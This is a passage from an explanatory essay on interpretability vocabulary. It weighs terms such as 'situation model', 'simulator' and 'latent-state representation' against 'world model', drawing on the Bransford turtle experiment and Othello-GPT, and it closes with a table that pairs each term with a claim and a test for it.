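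For ordinary text, psychology has a more specific term, "situation model", which means a reader's representation of the situation that a text describes. In 1983 Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch distinguished it from memory for the text's wording and for its statements. A 1972 experiment by John Bransford and colleagues shows the difference. People heard a sentence such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them". Later they often failed to notice when "it" replaced "them", because a fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log. When the turtles rested beside the log, the two versions described different situations, and people could tell them apart more easily.

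The same idea gives a test for language models, similar to the compression and distinction tests. A language model with a situation model should answer questions about the fish the same way after both versions if the turtles are on the log, but not if they are beside it. To show that a situation model inside the network produces these answers, researchers would also have to find the fish's position in the activations and edit it. "Situation model" fits the story of Anna's key better than any other candidate term. It fits Othello-GPT only by analogy, with the list of moves as the text and the board as the situation.

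"Simulator" is the strongest of these terms, because it implies that the model can predict the results of actions nobody has taken. The original Othello editing experiments tested only the next move, so they don't justify the term.

No single term can replace "world model", mainly because people use it to make different claims. For Othello-GPT, it is most precise to say that the network represents the board in its activations and uses that representation to predict legal moves. Terms like "common sense" and "long-term memory" are more useful for other claims.

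| Term | A claim it states well | A test for that claim | Covers the board in Othello-GPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | The model knows that a trophy too big for a suitcase won't fit in it | Varied everyday questions, without cues in the wording | No |
| Long-term memory | The model has stored where the Space Needle is | The fact is available in unrelated prompts, and a weight edit carries over to related questions | No, only the rules |
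| Working memory | The model still has the first move available at move 30 | Questions about early input after long delays | Only how long it lasts |
| Understanding | The model has found the rule behind many separate facts | New cases that the rule covers and memory doesn't, plus a check of the internal mechanism | Yes, but with further claims |
| State tracking | The model keeps the discs correct throughout a game | Probes or questions after every move, including unusual ones | Yes |
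| Latent-state representation | The activations contain the colour of D4, and the model uses it | A probe that beats a strong baseline, followed by an edit | Yes, most exactly |
| Situation model | The model represents who has Anna's key | Different wordings of one situation and similar wordings of different ones, followed by an edit | By analogy |
| Simulator | The model can work out where a series of untried moves would lead | Edit the state, apply several actions and compare each result with the rules | Only the starting position |
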